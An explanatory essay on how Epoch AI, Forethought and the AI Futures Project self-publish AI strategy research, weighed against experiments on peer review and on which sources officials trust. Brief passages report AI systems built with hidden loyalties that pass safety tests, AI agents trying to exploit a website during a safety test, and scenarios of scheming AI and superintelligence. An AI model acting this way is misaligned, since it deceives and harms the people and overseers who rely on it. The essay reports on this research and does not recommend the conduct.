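# AI strategy research institutes that publish on their own websites: credibility, readership and quality without refereeing

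## What these organizations are and why they publish on their own websites

AI macrostrategy is research on which large-scale choices about advanced AI will most affect the long-run future. Researchers ask how soon AI systems might replace human researchers, who would hold power if that happened, and what governments and companies could usefully do beforehand. The field is small, and much of the work is done outside university departments. Epoch AI, Forethought and the AI Futures Project are three nonprofits near its center, though Epoch mainly gathers data that others use in their arguments and doesn't do macrostrategy in the strict sense. All three publish most of their work on their own websites rather than in journals.

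Academic work normally goes through refereeing, also called peer review, before it is published. The author sends a manuscript to a journal or, often in computer science, to a conference. An editor decides whether the subject fits, then picks specialists to read the manuscript, usually without telling the author who they are. These referees report errors, weak evidence and earlier work that the author has missed. Based on their reports, the editor can reject the paper or require changes first. In self-publication, the organization that did the work releases it on a site it controls, with no outside editor.

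A group that publishes its own work can ask excellent people to read a draft, but it chooses those readers and may ignore their advice. Nobody outside the group can stop the release or make it soften a title or add a missing test. Journals also keep one dated version of each paper and attach later corrections as separate notices, whereas a website's owner can change any page at any time, with or without recording the change.

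arXiv sits between the two. It is a free online repository where researchers post papers before refereeing or instead of it. Its moderators screen out submissions that are plainly not research, but they do not referee. A paper there has an abstract, numbered references and the general look of a journal article, so readers outside academia can easily mistake it for one.

### The three groups

Epoch AI is the oldest and largest. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 with volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models. Their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, did well enough that they set up an organization in April 2022. *Announcing Epoch* lists seven founding members. The *2022 impact report* records 13 people, equal to nine full-time posts, and a first grant of $1.96 million. Another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities,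 acted as fiscal sponsor, lending Epoch its legal and financial standing.

In early 2025 Epoch left its sponsor and became an independent charity with its own board. Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had 21 full-time staff that year, spent $5 million and raised $10.3 million. These are its latest annual totals. It can probably afford more now, because its *Funders* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, more than four times what it spent in 2025.

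Max Dalton, the philosopher William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024 and announced it in March 2025. According to their launch statement, the group grew out of Google documents and a series of seminars, and they built it from an older body, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, to get operations going. Forethought is a nonprofit company in Oxford with a second office in Berkeley. In November 2026 its *About us* page listed a team of 14, including nine researchers. Its *2025 Fundraiser* page gives two planned budgets for 2026, one of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts and one of $5.1 million for about 16.

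The AI Futures Project is the smallest, with seven named staff on its home page in December 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI, where he was a governance researcher, in mid-2024. Scott Alexander gives the background in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He volunteered for the project and co-wrote its first scenario, so this is a colleague's account. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that described the next five years of AI as a story with dates. He promised a sequel for 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could speculate about in public, so the sequel had to wait until he left.

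The group names its main funders on its home page but gives no budget there. The closest available figure comes second-hand from a copy of a grants table on Longterm Wiki, which shows $1,535,000 for the project in a 2025 round, plus $500,000 marked separately.

The three groups together have more than forty people, some of whom hold posts in more than one group. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Davidson of Forethought as a board member and Kokotajlo as a research advisor. A reader should not count one group's praise or citation of another as an outside opinion.

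### The gap they say they fill

Forethought's founders present it as a successor to three bodies, listed on its *Donate* page, that worked on the same questions and no longer exist. One is the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's center at Oxford University for research on humanity's long-term prospects, which closed in 2024. Another is the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good. The third is a team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The team did what Open Philanthropy called worldview investigations, which was research on big-picture questions, such as when AI might transform the economy, whose answers affected where Open Philanthropy gave money.

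The three published differently. The Global Priorities Institute was the most conventionally academic, and its staff wrote for philosophy and economics journals. The Worldview Investigations team wrote very long reports for its employer, a grant-maker, and for other interested readers. Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines from that team circulated as a Google document, and James Tillman of Forethought still linked to that version in a November 2026 essay in *ForeWord*, Forethought's newsletter. In its launch statement and on its *Careers* page, Forethought names the Future of Humanity Institute and the Worldview Investigations team as models for its style. It leaves out the Global Priorities Institute, which fits with how Forethought publishes its own work.

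Forethought's case for funding such work is that research on neglected and important topics has a surprisingly strong record. Its example is early writing on AI risk by Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, which looked eccentric at the time and later gave rise to a whole field, though Forethought adds that these writers did not get everything right. But the argument starts from the people who succeeded. People who worked on a neglected topic and turned out to be wrong did not start a field, so they are easy to overlook, and without a count of them the record could be good or poor.

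Epoch's case is more modest and easier to check. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, recalls that there was little public analysis of the trends driving AI when the group began. He argues that, by default, a few people inside the companies hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers see a limited and delayed version of it. He compares Epoch with Our World in Data, Stanford's AI Index and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, among others, and finds that none does quite the same work. Unlike the other two groups, Epoch declines to make policy recommendations.

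The AI Futures Project saw a need for a story with dates in it. Alexander concedes that others had already written AI scenarios, but claims that AI 2027 is more detailed and better at showing its reasoning. He hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or, failing that, get people to say exactly where they disagreed.

### What they put out

Epoch AI publishes the clearest counts. The 2025 column below gives its figures. The 2024 figures are approximate because they are calculated from the 2025 figures and the rates of change Epoch AI reported.

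| Epoch AI's output | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter issues | 40 | 4 |
| Data insights | 38 | 14 |
| Reports and papers | 14 | 20 |
| Interviews and explainer videos | 14 | 2 |
| Podcast episodes | 5 | 0 |
| New data explorers | 4 | 2 |

The number of reports and papers fell by 30% while the number of other items grew, so their share of all items dropped from nearly half to about one in eight. Counting items overstates how much of Epoch's work goes into short pieces. Epoch expects an investigation that ends in a detailed report to take roughly three months, and an issue of a newsletter that appears most weeks must take far less. Even so, work that a journal could in principle referee is now a small minority of what Epoch releases.

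Forethought relies mainly on long reports, which carry an argument from its premises to a recommendation. One of the best known, which features in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that advanced AI would let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone; people who run AI projects could build hidden loyalties into systems that pass every safety test; and senior insiders could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. The proposed remedies follow from these mechanisms and include audits for secret loyalties and a rule that several parties share access to the most capable systems. Nobody can test most of this by experiment, so critics have to challenge the steps of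 the argument.

Epoch AI uses the word "report" more loosely. In November 2026, the reports listed in its *Our latest work* included a new statistical method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score), a study of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, and an account of how AI agents had tried to exploit Epoch's website during someone else's safety test.

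A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, offered as a prediction and backed by models. The leading example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published on April 3, 2025. In it, AI agents that write software become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, follows by early 2028. Readers can check the forecasts behind the story in five technical supplements, which SHRM, the professional body for human resources staff, lists with their authors. The supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff (the speed of progress once AI does the research), the goals that AI systems would have, and security. A story needs one set of dates, which may differ from its authors' own forecasts. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander told readers to treat *AI 2027* as roughly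 an 80th-percentile fast case, and disclosed that Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028.

The AI Futures Project released its second scenario, *AI 2040*, on July 9, 2026. It looks much like the first, *AI 2027*, but describes "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Because it is a recommendation, future events can't prove it right or wrong in the way they can test *AI 2027*. The project also maintains an interactive model of AI progress and runs tabletop exercises in which participants play governments, companies or AI systems. More than 200 people have taken part in an exercise, according to the SHRM listing.

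Readers use data explorers to look things up. Epoch built one for the largest AI data centers from satellite images and building permits, and it shows their computing capacity, power use and construction schedules. Staff keep adding to such a database for as long as it runs, so there is never a finished manuscript to send to an editor. A data insight presents one graph and one conclusion from this sort of material in a form that is easy to cite. One that Epoch published on December 3, 2026, found that American adults correctly picked out images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

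Newsletters carry opinion and half-formed ideas. Epoch's *Gradient Updates* runs commentary by individual authors, including guests, and Epoch allows speculation there when it seems appropriate. Forethought's newsletter comes out roughly weekly. In the November essay that links to Cotra's report, Tillman proposes the term "compute extrapolation" for the ability of some AI models to keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they used on any task in training. He also sets out what he "currently" believes about it. This is a reasonable use of a newsletter, as long as nobody later cites the essay as an established result.

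In the November 10, 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity and what that might do to nuclear deterrence.

Some of the work is never published, so outsiders can't judge it. Forethought shares some pieces only privately, and Epoch writes private reports for clients, although it usually tries to release the underlying data.

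### Reasons for doing without a journal

Speed is the reason these groups state most plainly. Epoch commits on its site to act with urgency, saying that time is its scarcest resource and that early feedback is how it keeps up. On November 18, 2026, seven weeks after the third quarter ended, it published an estimate that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter. The day before, it had published tests of six AI models, including the two that then led its index, on real tasks from its own office. Refereeing commonly takes months, and by then readers would have wanted to know about newer models. The argument is much weaker for a moral essay on how good the far future could be, because a year's delay would matter little.

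Control over timing also lets an institute change its release date and coordinate with the press. *AI 2040* missed one intended date and then came out ahead of a later one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group first shared it with a news outlet, and the resulting story, Axios' *First look* (2026), appeared the same day as the paper. Academic authors also seek press coverage, but usually after an editor has accepted the paper.

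These organizations also publish on their own websites because some of their work doesn't suit a journal's format. A journal article cannot easily hold a database that changes weekly or a model whose assumptions the reader can alter, and few journals have room for their longer work. Forethought cross-posts its work to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, where its page lists reading times of 48 and 52 minutes for two of the essays in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series. *AI 2027* would have lost the detail that its authors considered the whole point if it had been cut to journal length.

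Subject matter is probably another reason these groups publish on their own websites, though none of them says outright that journals rejected its work. Forethought's researchers write about deals with AI systems, the governance of space resources and the rights of digital minds, often drawing on economics, history and computer science in a single report. It is hard to say which journal would suit such a report, or where its editor would find referees competent in all of it. Staff at these nonprofits also have less career incentive to publish in journals than lecturers, who need refereed articles to win promotion. The staff answer to donors and directors who read the reports themselves.

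Forethought is more explicit about wanting freedom. Its launch statement promises research "unrestricted by the current Overton window", the range of ideas that mainstream debate treats as respectable at a given time, and one of its principles is to stay open to weird ideas and judge them by plausibility and importance. The case for this freedom has some merit, since referees can be conservative and might have been cold to a paper on AI-run coups a few years ago. But referees may also reject a strange paper because its evidence is poor. A group that avoids refereeing loses that check too, so it needs another way to catch bad ideas.

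Senior researchers at Forethought publish freely, there is no party line, and the group tells job applicants that it is happy for staff to publish things that colleagues strongly dispute. That seems healthy inside a research group. But it also means that a reader who sees Forethought's name on a report knows who employed the author, and little about whether the author's colleagues believe the conclusion.

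Another principle in the launch statement is "Communicate to the nerds". The founders planned to write mostly for policy specialists in think tanks, companies and government who already think about AI, and to leave direct work with policymakers to others. They expected to publish "likely on our website and in arXiv papers". For these specialists, a journal adds delay and perhaps a paywall. Forethought has since relaxed the principle. It now lists policymakers focused on transformative AI and the general public among its readers, and a staff member works with companies on audits and with think tanks on draft legislation. A legislator's assistant is less likely than a specialist to spot a weak step in an argument, and so gains more from someone else having checked it.

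Anyone can object to an openly published paper, and on the EA Forum they can do so in public comments below the text. The forum's page lists 20 pieces by Forethought or MacAskill from March to June 2026. About half had no comments, including the two longest. Some of those essays had been on Forethought's own site since August 2025, and readers may have argued about them elsewhere or by email. But publishing on the web doesn't guarantee any written criticism, whereas an editor who sends a paper to two referees can expect two reports.

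None of the groups rules out academic publishing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which Sevilla calls Epoch's most cited paper, appeared at a refereed conference on neural networks in 2022, and Epoch's study of whether developers will run out of human-written training text appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Epoch also wrote a paper with Google DeepMind researchers on how to compare scores across different benchmarks, and developed its capabilities index from that method. Forethought says its outputs can include academic papers but are usually reports on its website. On its *Donate* page, it counts "over 20 research papers" in the first year, though "paper" there may not mean what it would on an academic's CV.

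## Experiments on what refereeing catches and on which sources officials believe

An institute loses something by skipping refereeing only if referees would have improved its work or a journal's name would have made readers trust it more. The most useful experiments on referees come from medicine and machine learning, and the closest experiment on readers' trust comes from a Canadian province's civil service.

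### Errors planted in medical papers

The simplest way to test referees is to give them a paper with known mistakes and count how many they report. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee et al. took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Smith (1997), then the BMJ's editor, wrote in the editorial *Peer review* that nobody had found more than five and 16% had found none. The researchers also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change helped reviewers find more weaknesses, though those who didn't know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection.

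A larger trial at the same journal gave much the same result. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers reporting randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance. They sent the papers one at a time, several months apart, to three groups of reviewers, about 600 people in all, and offered training to two of the groups after the first paper. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on predatory publishers and peer review. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the data in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* and found that reviewers had reported an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or between 29% and 33%.

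The reviewers were better at judging whether to reject a paper than at finding its errors. The papers were bad enough that rejection was the right recommendation, and before any training, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the study and 58% of those who dropped out recommended rejecting the first one. Most reviewers therefore reached the right conclusion after finding fewer than a third of the paper's nine major errors, but at least three in ten did not recommend rejection.

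One explanation for the missed errors is that busy reviewers stop looking once the case against a paper is strong enough. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care, described doing this in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, answering an article in which Smith had dismissed peer review as ineffective. As an unknowing test reviewer for the BMJ, she had listed three fatal flaws, offered to look for more if the editors wanted them, and heard nothing back. So counts of errors found must understate what some reviewers could see. But this can't explain the whole shortfall, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than the others. Fewer than 40% of them noticed biased randomization, a basic fault in how a trial assigns people to groups, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

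Editors usually ask more than one referee. If each referee has a 29% chance of finding any given error and they work separately, two will together find about half of the errors (1 − 0.71²) and three about 64%. These figures are upper limits, because some errors are easier to see than others and referees tend to notice the same ones.

Short training has done little to help reviewers find more errors. On the second BMJ paper, trained reviewers found about three major errors and untrained ones about two, but six months after the training the advantage was no longer clear. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. It also found some evidence that adding a statistician to the usual reviewers helps.

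Referees also look harder at results they don't like. In a trial summarized in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, 210 reviewers at two orthopedics journals each received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, rated its methods higher, and found more errors in the no-difference version.

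None of these trials compares refereeing with no refereeing. Smith complained in 1997 that nobody had run the equivalent of a placebo trial, in which some papers go to referees and others go straight to print for readers to correct. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* reports that a few years later the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. This lack of evidence does not prove that refereeing does nothing. A check that finds a third of the serious errors is still useful, particularly to a reader who would have found none.

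### The same paper before two committees

Many papers have no decisive mistake, so referees have to judge whether the work is good enough. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured how consistently its referees make this judgment. Each time, they picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, revisited their experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

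| NeurIPS experiment | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawals) | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The chance figures assume that both committees accept papers at random. If each accepts a share *p* of the papers, they will disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than this. Still, each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Rejections were more consistent, since a paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

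Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers of papers on which the two committees disagreed what the other committee had written. In 48% of the answers the reviewer called the paper a borderline case with no real dispute, in 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer conceded that the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The organizers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other had found a flaw that the organizers considered fatal.

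The 2021 committees agreed least about which papers deserved special presentation. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The organizers calculated that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, as measured against chance. Some authors, knowing they had two sets of reviews, wrote a full reply only to the more favorable set, which probably inflated the measured disagreement between the committees.

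Cortes and Lawrence also modeled each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With general harshness removed, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

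They then compared the scores with how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2021. The correlation was not significant among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and weak among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure influence, not correctness, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect. But the finding fits the BMJ trials, where most reviewers could recognize a very bad paper.

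Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and be useless. If reviewers will make mistakes anyway, some inconsistency may help, because it gives an unpopular kind of paper a chance somewhere.

### Which sources officials believe

A referee's approval might still be valuable to an institute if it persuades the people the institute writes for. Academics have long had a privileged position with governments, but Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, noted a view that the growth of think tanks and advocacy groups was changing this. Carey Doberstein, then a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, tested this view in an experiment later published as *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017). He asked public servants in the province to read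 policy studies and rate their credibility, and he randomly varied which organization a study appeared to come from.

According to *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), a press release from Doberstein's university, UBC Okanagan, many of the public servants found a study more credible when it was labelled as coming from a university rather than a think tank or an advocacy group. Doberstein assigned the labels at random, so differences in research quality can't explain this. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, written for a general audience in Public Health Post, he warned that think-tank reports may get wide press coverage and then "hit a brick wall in government", because many officials seem to think that most such research lacks credibility.

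Within a year, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) repeated and extended the first experiment. Its title suggests that its author thought there was a wide credibility gap between academics on one side and think tanks and advocacy groups on the other.

Officials elsewhere also respond to who delivers the research. Hawkins et al., in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, ran a randomized trial with more than 2,000 government officials in Peru. They tested different messages promoting a website they had built, which summarized over 400 studies. Officials responded far better when the messages came from American students than when they came from Peruvian ones, although the website was the same. The messenger's gender made no difference, and neither did telling officials that other people were interested.

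The Canadian result is discouraging for the AI institutes, but Doberstein varied the kind of organization, not whether referees had approved the study. A professor's unrefereed working paper would have carried the favored university label, and a think tank's refereed article would not. The officials may have assumed that experts had checked university work, or they may have thought that a university had less of a political agenda. If the second explanation is right, a journal article would do little for an institute's standing, and a university co-author would do more. The officials were also rating ordinary policy studies, several years before any of the three AI groups existed. In addition, people can rate a source as less credible and still use what it says when they need an answer and nobody else has one.

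### The argument over refereeing AI strategy

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader broadly sympathetic to *AI 2027* made one of the better arguments for refereeing in this field. The reader wrote that an intelligent outsider trying to work out whom to believe about AI risk has no obvious ranking of sources and no institution whose approval settles much. The reader also passed on a complaint from someone who had taken an AI safety course and joined a forecasting exercise on existential risk. In neither activity had this person seen the people most worried about AI support their claims with refereed papers, and the person concluded that they were avoiding peer review. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since speed and format are also plausible reasons for not using journals, but an outsider can't easily tell these motives apart.

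The reader also reported that the economist Tyler Cowen thought *AI 2027* should have been submitted to a journal, and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the public argument over it "IS the peer review."

One of the project's authors replied that their top priority was to be correct, followed by writing clearly for a wide audience, and that seeking prestige did not seem to be his strength. Better-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were already saying that the risks were real. The reader also objected to this, saying that after the 2008 financial crisis many people could claim to have predicted it, including some who predicted a crash every year, and it took time and trusted institutions to work out who deserved credit. A forecaster who turns out to be right about AI may have the same problem, and by the time people recognize this, it could be too late to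 use the advice.

Lisa Wells made a similar point about science in general in the letter printed under Greenhalgh's. She wrote that arXiv has both good and bad work, but a reader must know enough about the subject to tell which is which. This seems the strongest reason to want referees for the institutes' work, now that groups such as Forethought also write for policymakers and the public. The NeurIPS data suggest that referees could serve such readers reasonably well, since outsiders mostly need someone to remove the worst work.

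The usual reply is that hardly anyone is qualified to referee work that crosses so many fields. Those who come closest often work at the same few organizations, so an editor would have to choose between referees who know too little and referees too close to the authors.

The reply is only partly convincing. According to the reader on the project's blog, *AI 2027* drew on feedback from more than 100 experts, so plenty of people can say something useful about such a forecast. But there was no editor who could insist on answers to their feedback. Each referee also doesn't have to understand everything. With a report on AI-enabled coups, an editor could send the claims about AI systems to a machine learning researcher and the claims about how coups happen to a historian. The BMJ trial offers some support for dividing the work this way, because its papers were outside many reviewers' own specialties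 and the planted errors were faults of method that apply across medicine.

Public comment after publication is the obvious substitute for refereeing, and medical publishers were experimenting with it in the 1990s. Smith's editorial describes how the *Medical Journal of Australia* put accepted papers online with the referees' comments, about two months before printing them, and invited readers to respond. Everyone involved liked the arrangement, but few papers changed. Those papers had already passed referees, so readers perhaps had less to find. The Cochrane Collaboration asked for comments at an earlier stage, on the plans for its reviews, and some plans changed. It also expected its authors to update their reviews in response to important criticism. An institute could easily make the same commitment.

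### How far the results carry over

Medical trials are close to ideal for a referee because they follow a standard design and people who read many of them know what usually goes wrong. If reviewers miss about two-thirds of the major errors in these trials, they are unlikely to do better on a 50-page argument about the governance of space, for which no list of common faults exists. The figures apply best to work with definite right and wrong answers, such as Epoch's statistical papers. Even there, a referee reads the text but rarely reruns the model or checks thousands of database entries.

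Judgments of importance and plausibility should transfer worse. At NeurIPS, about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' personal opinions, even though most papers in the field have experiments or proofs that a reviewer can examine. The share is probably higher for research that has neither. One small result from 2021 concerns a question much closer to what these institutes study. Reviewers could flag papers they thought raised ethical concerns, including harm to society. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common.

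A preliminary study published by the Peer Review Congress, an organization that holds conferences on research into refereeing, found that the BMJ's reviewers were effective at dealing with errors in how researchers had run a study. They were much less aware of problems in what the study calls the mental model, the assumptions about how things work that make a result likely or unlikely in the first place. Data from a drug trial can sometimes correct mistaken assumptions, but a forecast of superintelligence or an essay about the far future depends mostly on its assumptions, and it may be years before any data arrive to test them.

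Referees who share that picture are likely to let it pass, and the orthopedics experiment suggests that those who dislike the conclusion will find more faults in the same methods. The problem is worse for an institute that picks its own early readers, since it can easily end up with people who already agree. An editor could at least choose referees from both sides. For *AI 2027* that would mean including someone who doubts that AI agents can greatly speed up AI research, because most of the later dates in the story depend on that speedup.

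## How drafts are checked before publication

All three groups check their work before they release it, and *AI 2027* had far more draft readers than a journal article normally gets. Public information about these checks comes mostly from the groups' own websites and their staff's descriptions. Nobody seems to have planted errors in a Forethought draft to see how many its readers catch, as the BMJ did with its reviewers, so these accounts are better evidence of how drafts are checked than of how well the checks work.

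### Forethought's seminars and draft comments

The most candid account of working at Forethought is an EA Forum post by Lizka, one of its researchers. Max Dalton had asked her to help draft a note about job openings. She warned him that her version would include criticism, and he told her to go ahead. Forethought had nine staff at the time, six of them researchers, and several of the staff replied below the post.

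According to Lizka, a project at Forethought usually begins with someone reading and thinking until they can write a reasonably coherent document. Colleagues comment on it, and the author then writes a new document or discusses the disagreements in the office chat or at a whiteboard. The team holds a weekly seminar, and staff spend some of their time on each other's early drafts. A colleague, probably Dalton, added that people comment on work in progress every week and that most of Forethought's pieces have more than one author. This means a second person has often worked through an argument before anyone else sees it.

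Some of the people who read drafts are affiliates rather than staff. MacAskill wrote in his reply that outsiders probably can't see how involved some affiliates are, and he named Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden. They know the subject well enough to spot problems that a stranger would miss. But Finnveden also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so an affiliate's comments are closer to a colleague's than to a referee's. Commenters also don't seem able to block publication, which fits Forethought's policy of letting senior researchers publish freely.

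Lizka wanted feedback to come at better moments in a project, though a colleague, probably Dalton, thought it was already good. Her larger complaint was that the team's views are too alike. She thought most of its work builds on a fairly narrow cluster of ideas about AI, roughly those of Joe Carlsmith, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who write about the risk that AI systems will work against their developers. Researchers who borrow a model from this cluster can adopt its background assumptions without noticing, and may end up with an inconsistent argument. Her example was the idea of making deals with AI systems that might be scheming (hiding aims of their own). She felt that such proposals rest on many unstated assumptions about what kind of entity the AI would be. Further comments on a draft won't expose an assumption if all the commenters share it.

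A research fellow who had joined six weeks earlier similarly worried that Forethought was "a bit of an echo chamber" whose members held unusual and highly correlated views. The fellow had previously done empirical research and sometimes missed its quick feedback from reality.

The colleague, probably Dalton, accepted most of Lizka's criticisms and hoped that the new hires would bring more perspectives. MacAskill worried that people would think of Forethought as his organization and assume they had to share his worldview to join. He listed subjects the team disagrees on, including how likely an AI takeover is, whether to pause AI development, and whether the perspective behind his *Better Futures* essays is completely mistaken. He also conceded that the team lacked people who were deep in empirical detail, and gave *AI 2027* and its most thorough critics as examples of what he wanted.

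His list only partly addresses Lizka's concern, because people can disagree about all these subjects and still share the way of thinking she was questioning. She suspected that even the field's ordinary terms, such as "alignment" or "an AI", carry assumptions that Forethought shouldn't always rely on. Another colleague agreed that most of the team's views resemble those of the three writers, but thought people had mostly reached them by their own reasoning rather than by deferring. That would make the agreement somewhat better evidence that the views are right, but it wouldn't make colleagues more likely to question them in a draft.

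The staff also discussed how far outside their own views they should recruit. One colleague thought it would be frustrating to hire people with very different starting points, such as the "AI as normal technology" school, which expects AI's effects to depend mainly on how people deploy it. The same colleague thought a week's visit from them might be great. Another had drawn up a shortlist that included someone who doesn't believe AI will cause explosive growth, but expected mainstream academics focused on journal publishing to fit in badly. These concerns are reasonable for people who have to work together every day, but they matter much less for reviewers, who can read a draft without joining the staff.

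### How the AI 2027 team wrote its story

The AI Futures Project used many more outside readers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they wrote the story one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 to an ending, then threw it away and started again. They wrote the more hopeful ending afterwards, and it also went through several versions.

Eli Lifland gave more detail in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

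Writing the story was a kind of test. For a while, the authors tried to write an ending in which the world slows down long enough to solve alignment even if the problem turns out to be hard. They couldn't find a version with realistic international politics, and Lifland thought this failure was worth knowing about. The exercise is useful for finding missing steps in a plan, but only the authors judged what counted as realistic.

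The method also made some criticisms hard to act on. Lifland said that moving key events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team made few changes of that kind. The computing forecasts were ready early, and the team used them directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast AI would then improve, came later and mostly explained dates the team had already chosen. Readers' objections to minor events were therefore more likely to lead to changes than objections to the year.

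### How many people read it

The AI Futures Project has published different counts of its tabletop exercises and reviewers. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. On the scenario's About page, the project counts "more than a dozen" exercises in one place and over 30 in another, and puts the number of reviewers in the hundreds.

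All of these could be true. Twenty-five is more than a dozen, and the figure of over 30 may include sessions that the group ran for other purposes or after it had finished writing. Each exercise takes 8 to 14 players, so 25 would have between 200 and 350 places. That fits the project's claim that hundreds of different people took part, as long as few came twice. Perhaps hundreds of reviewers read some version and a little over 100 sent comments. This is a guess, so it is safer to quote the lower figures of about 25 exercises and over 100 people who gave feedback.

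The About page also thanks 79 reviewers. They include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that the AI industry exaggerates its progress, so at least one prominent skeptic saw the draft. But the list also includes Carlsmith, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, as well as MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. The small circle that Lizka considered too influential at Forethought was also checking *AI 2027*. Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*.

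A draft with many reviewers may also have parts that few of them examined. One of the authors has since acknowledged that almost nobody who received the later drafts looked at the write-up of the timelines model, which forecasts when AI will reach the story's first big milestone. On the podcast, Lifland credited two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with pointing out problems in that model after release.

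### What a tabletop exercise can test

The project's exercise lasts four hours. Its scenario opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most sessions end with superintelligence, but the events leading there vary. Governments sometimes leave the leading company in charge, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have ended in a world war.

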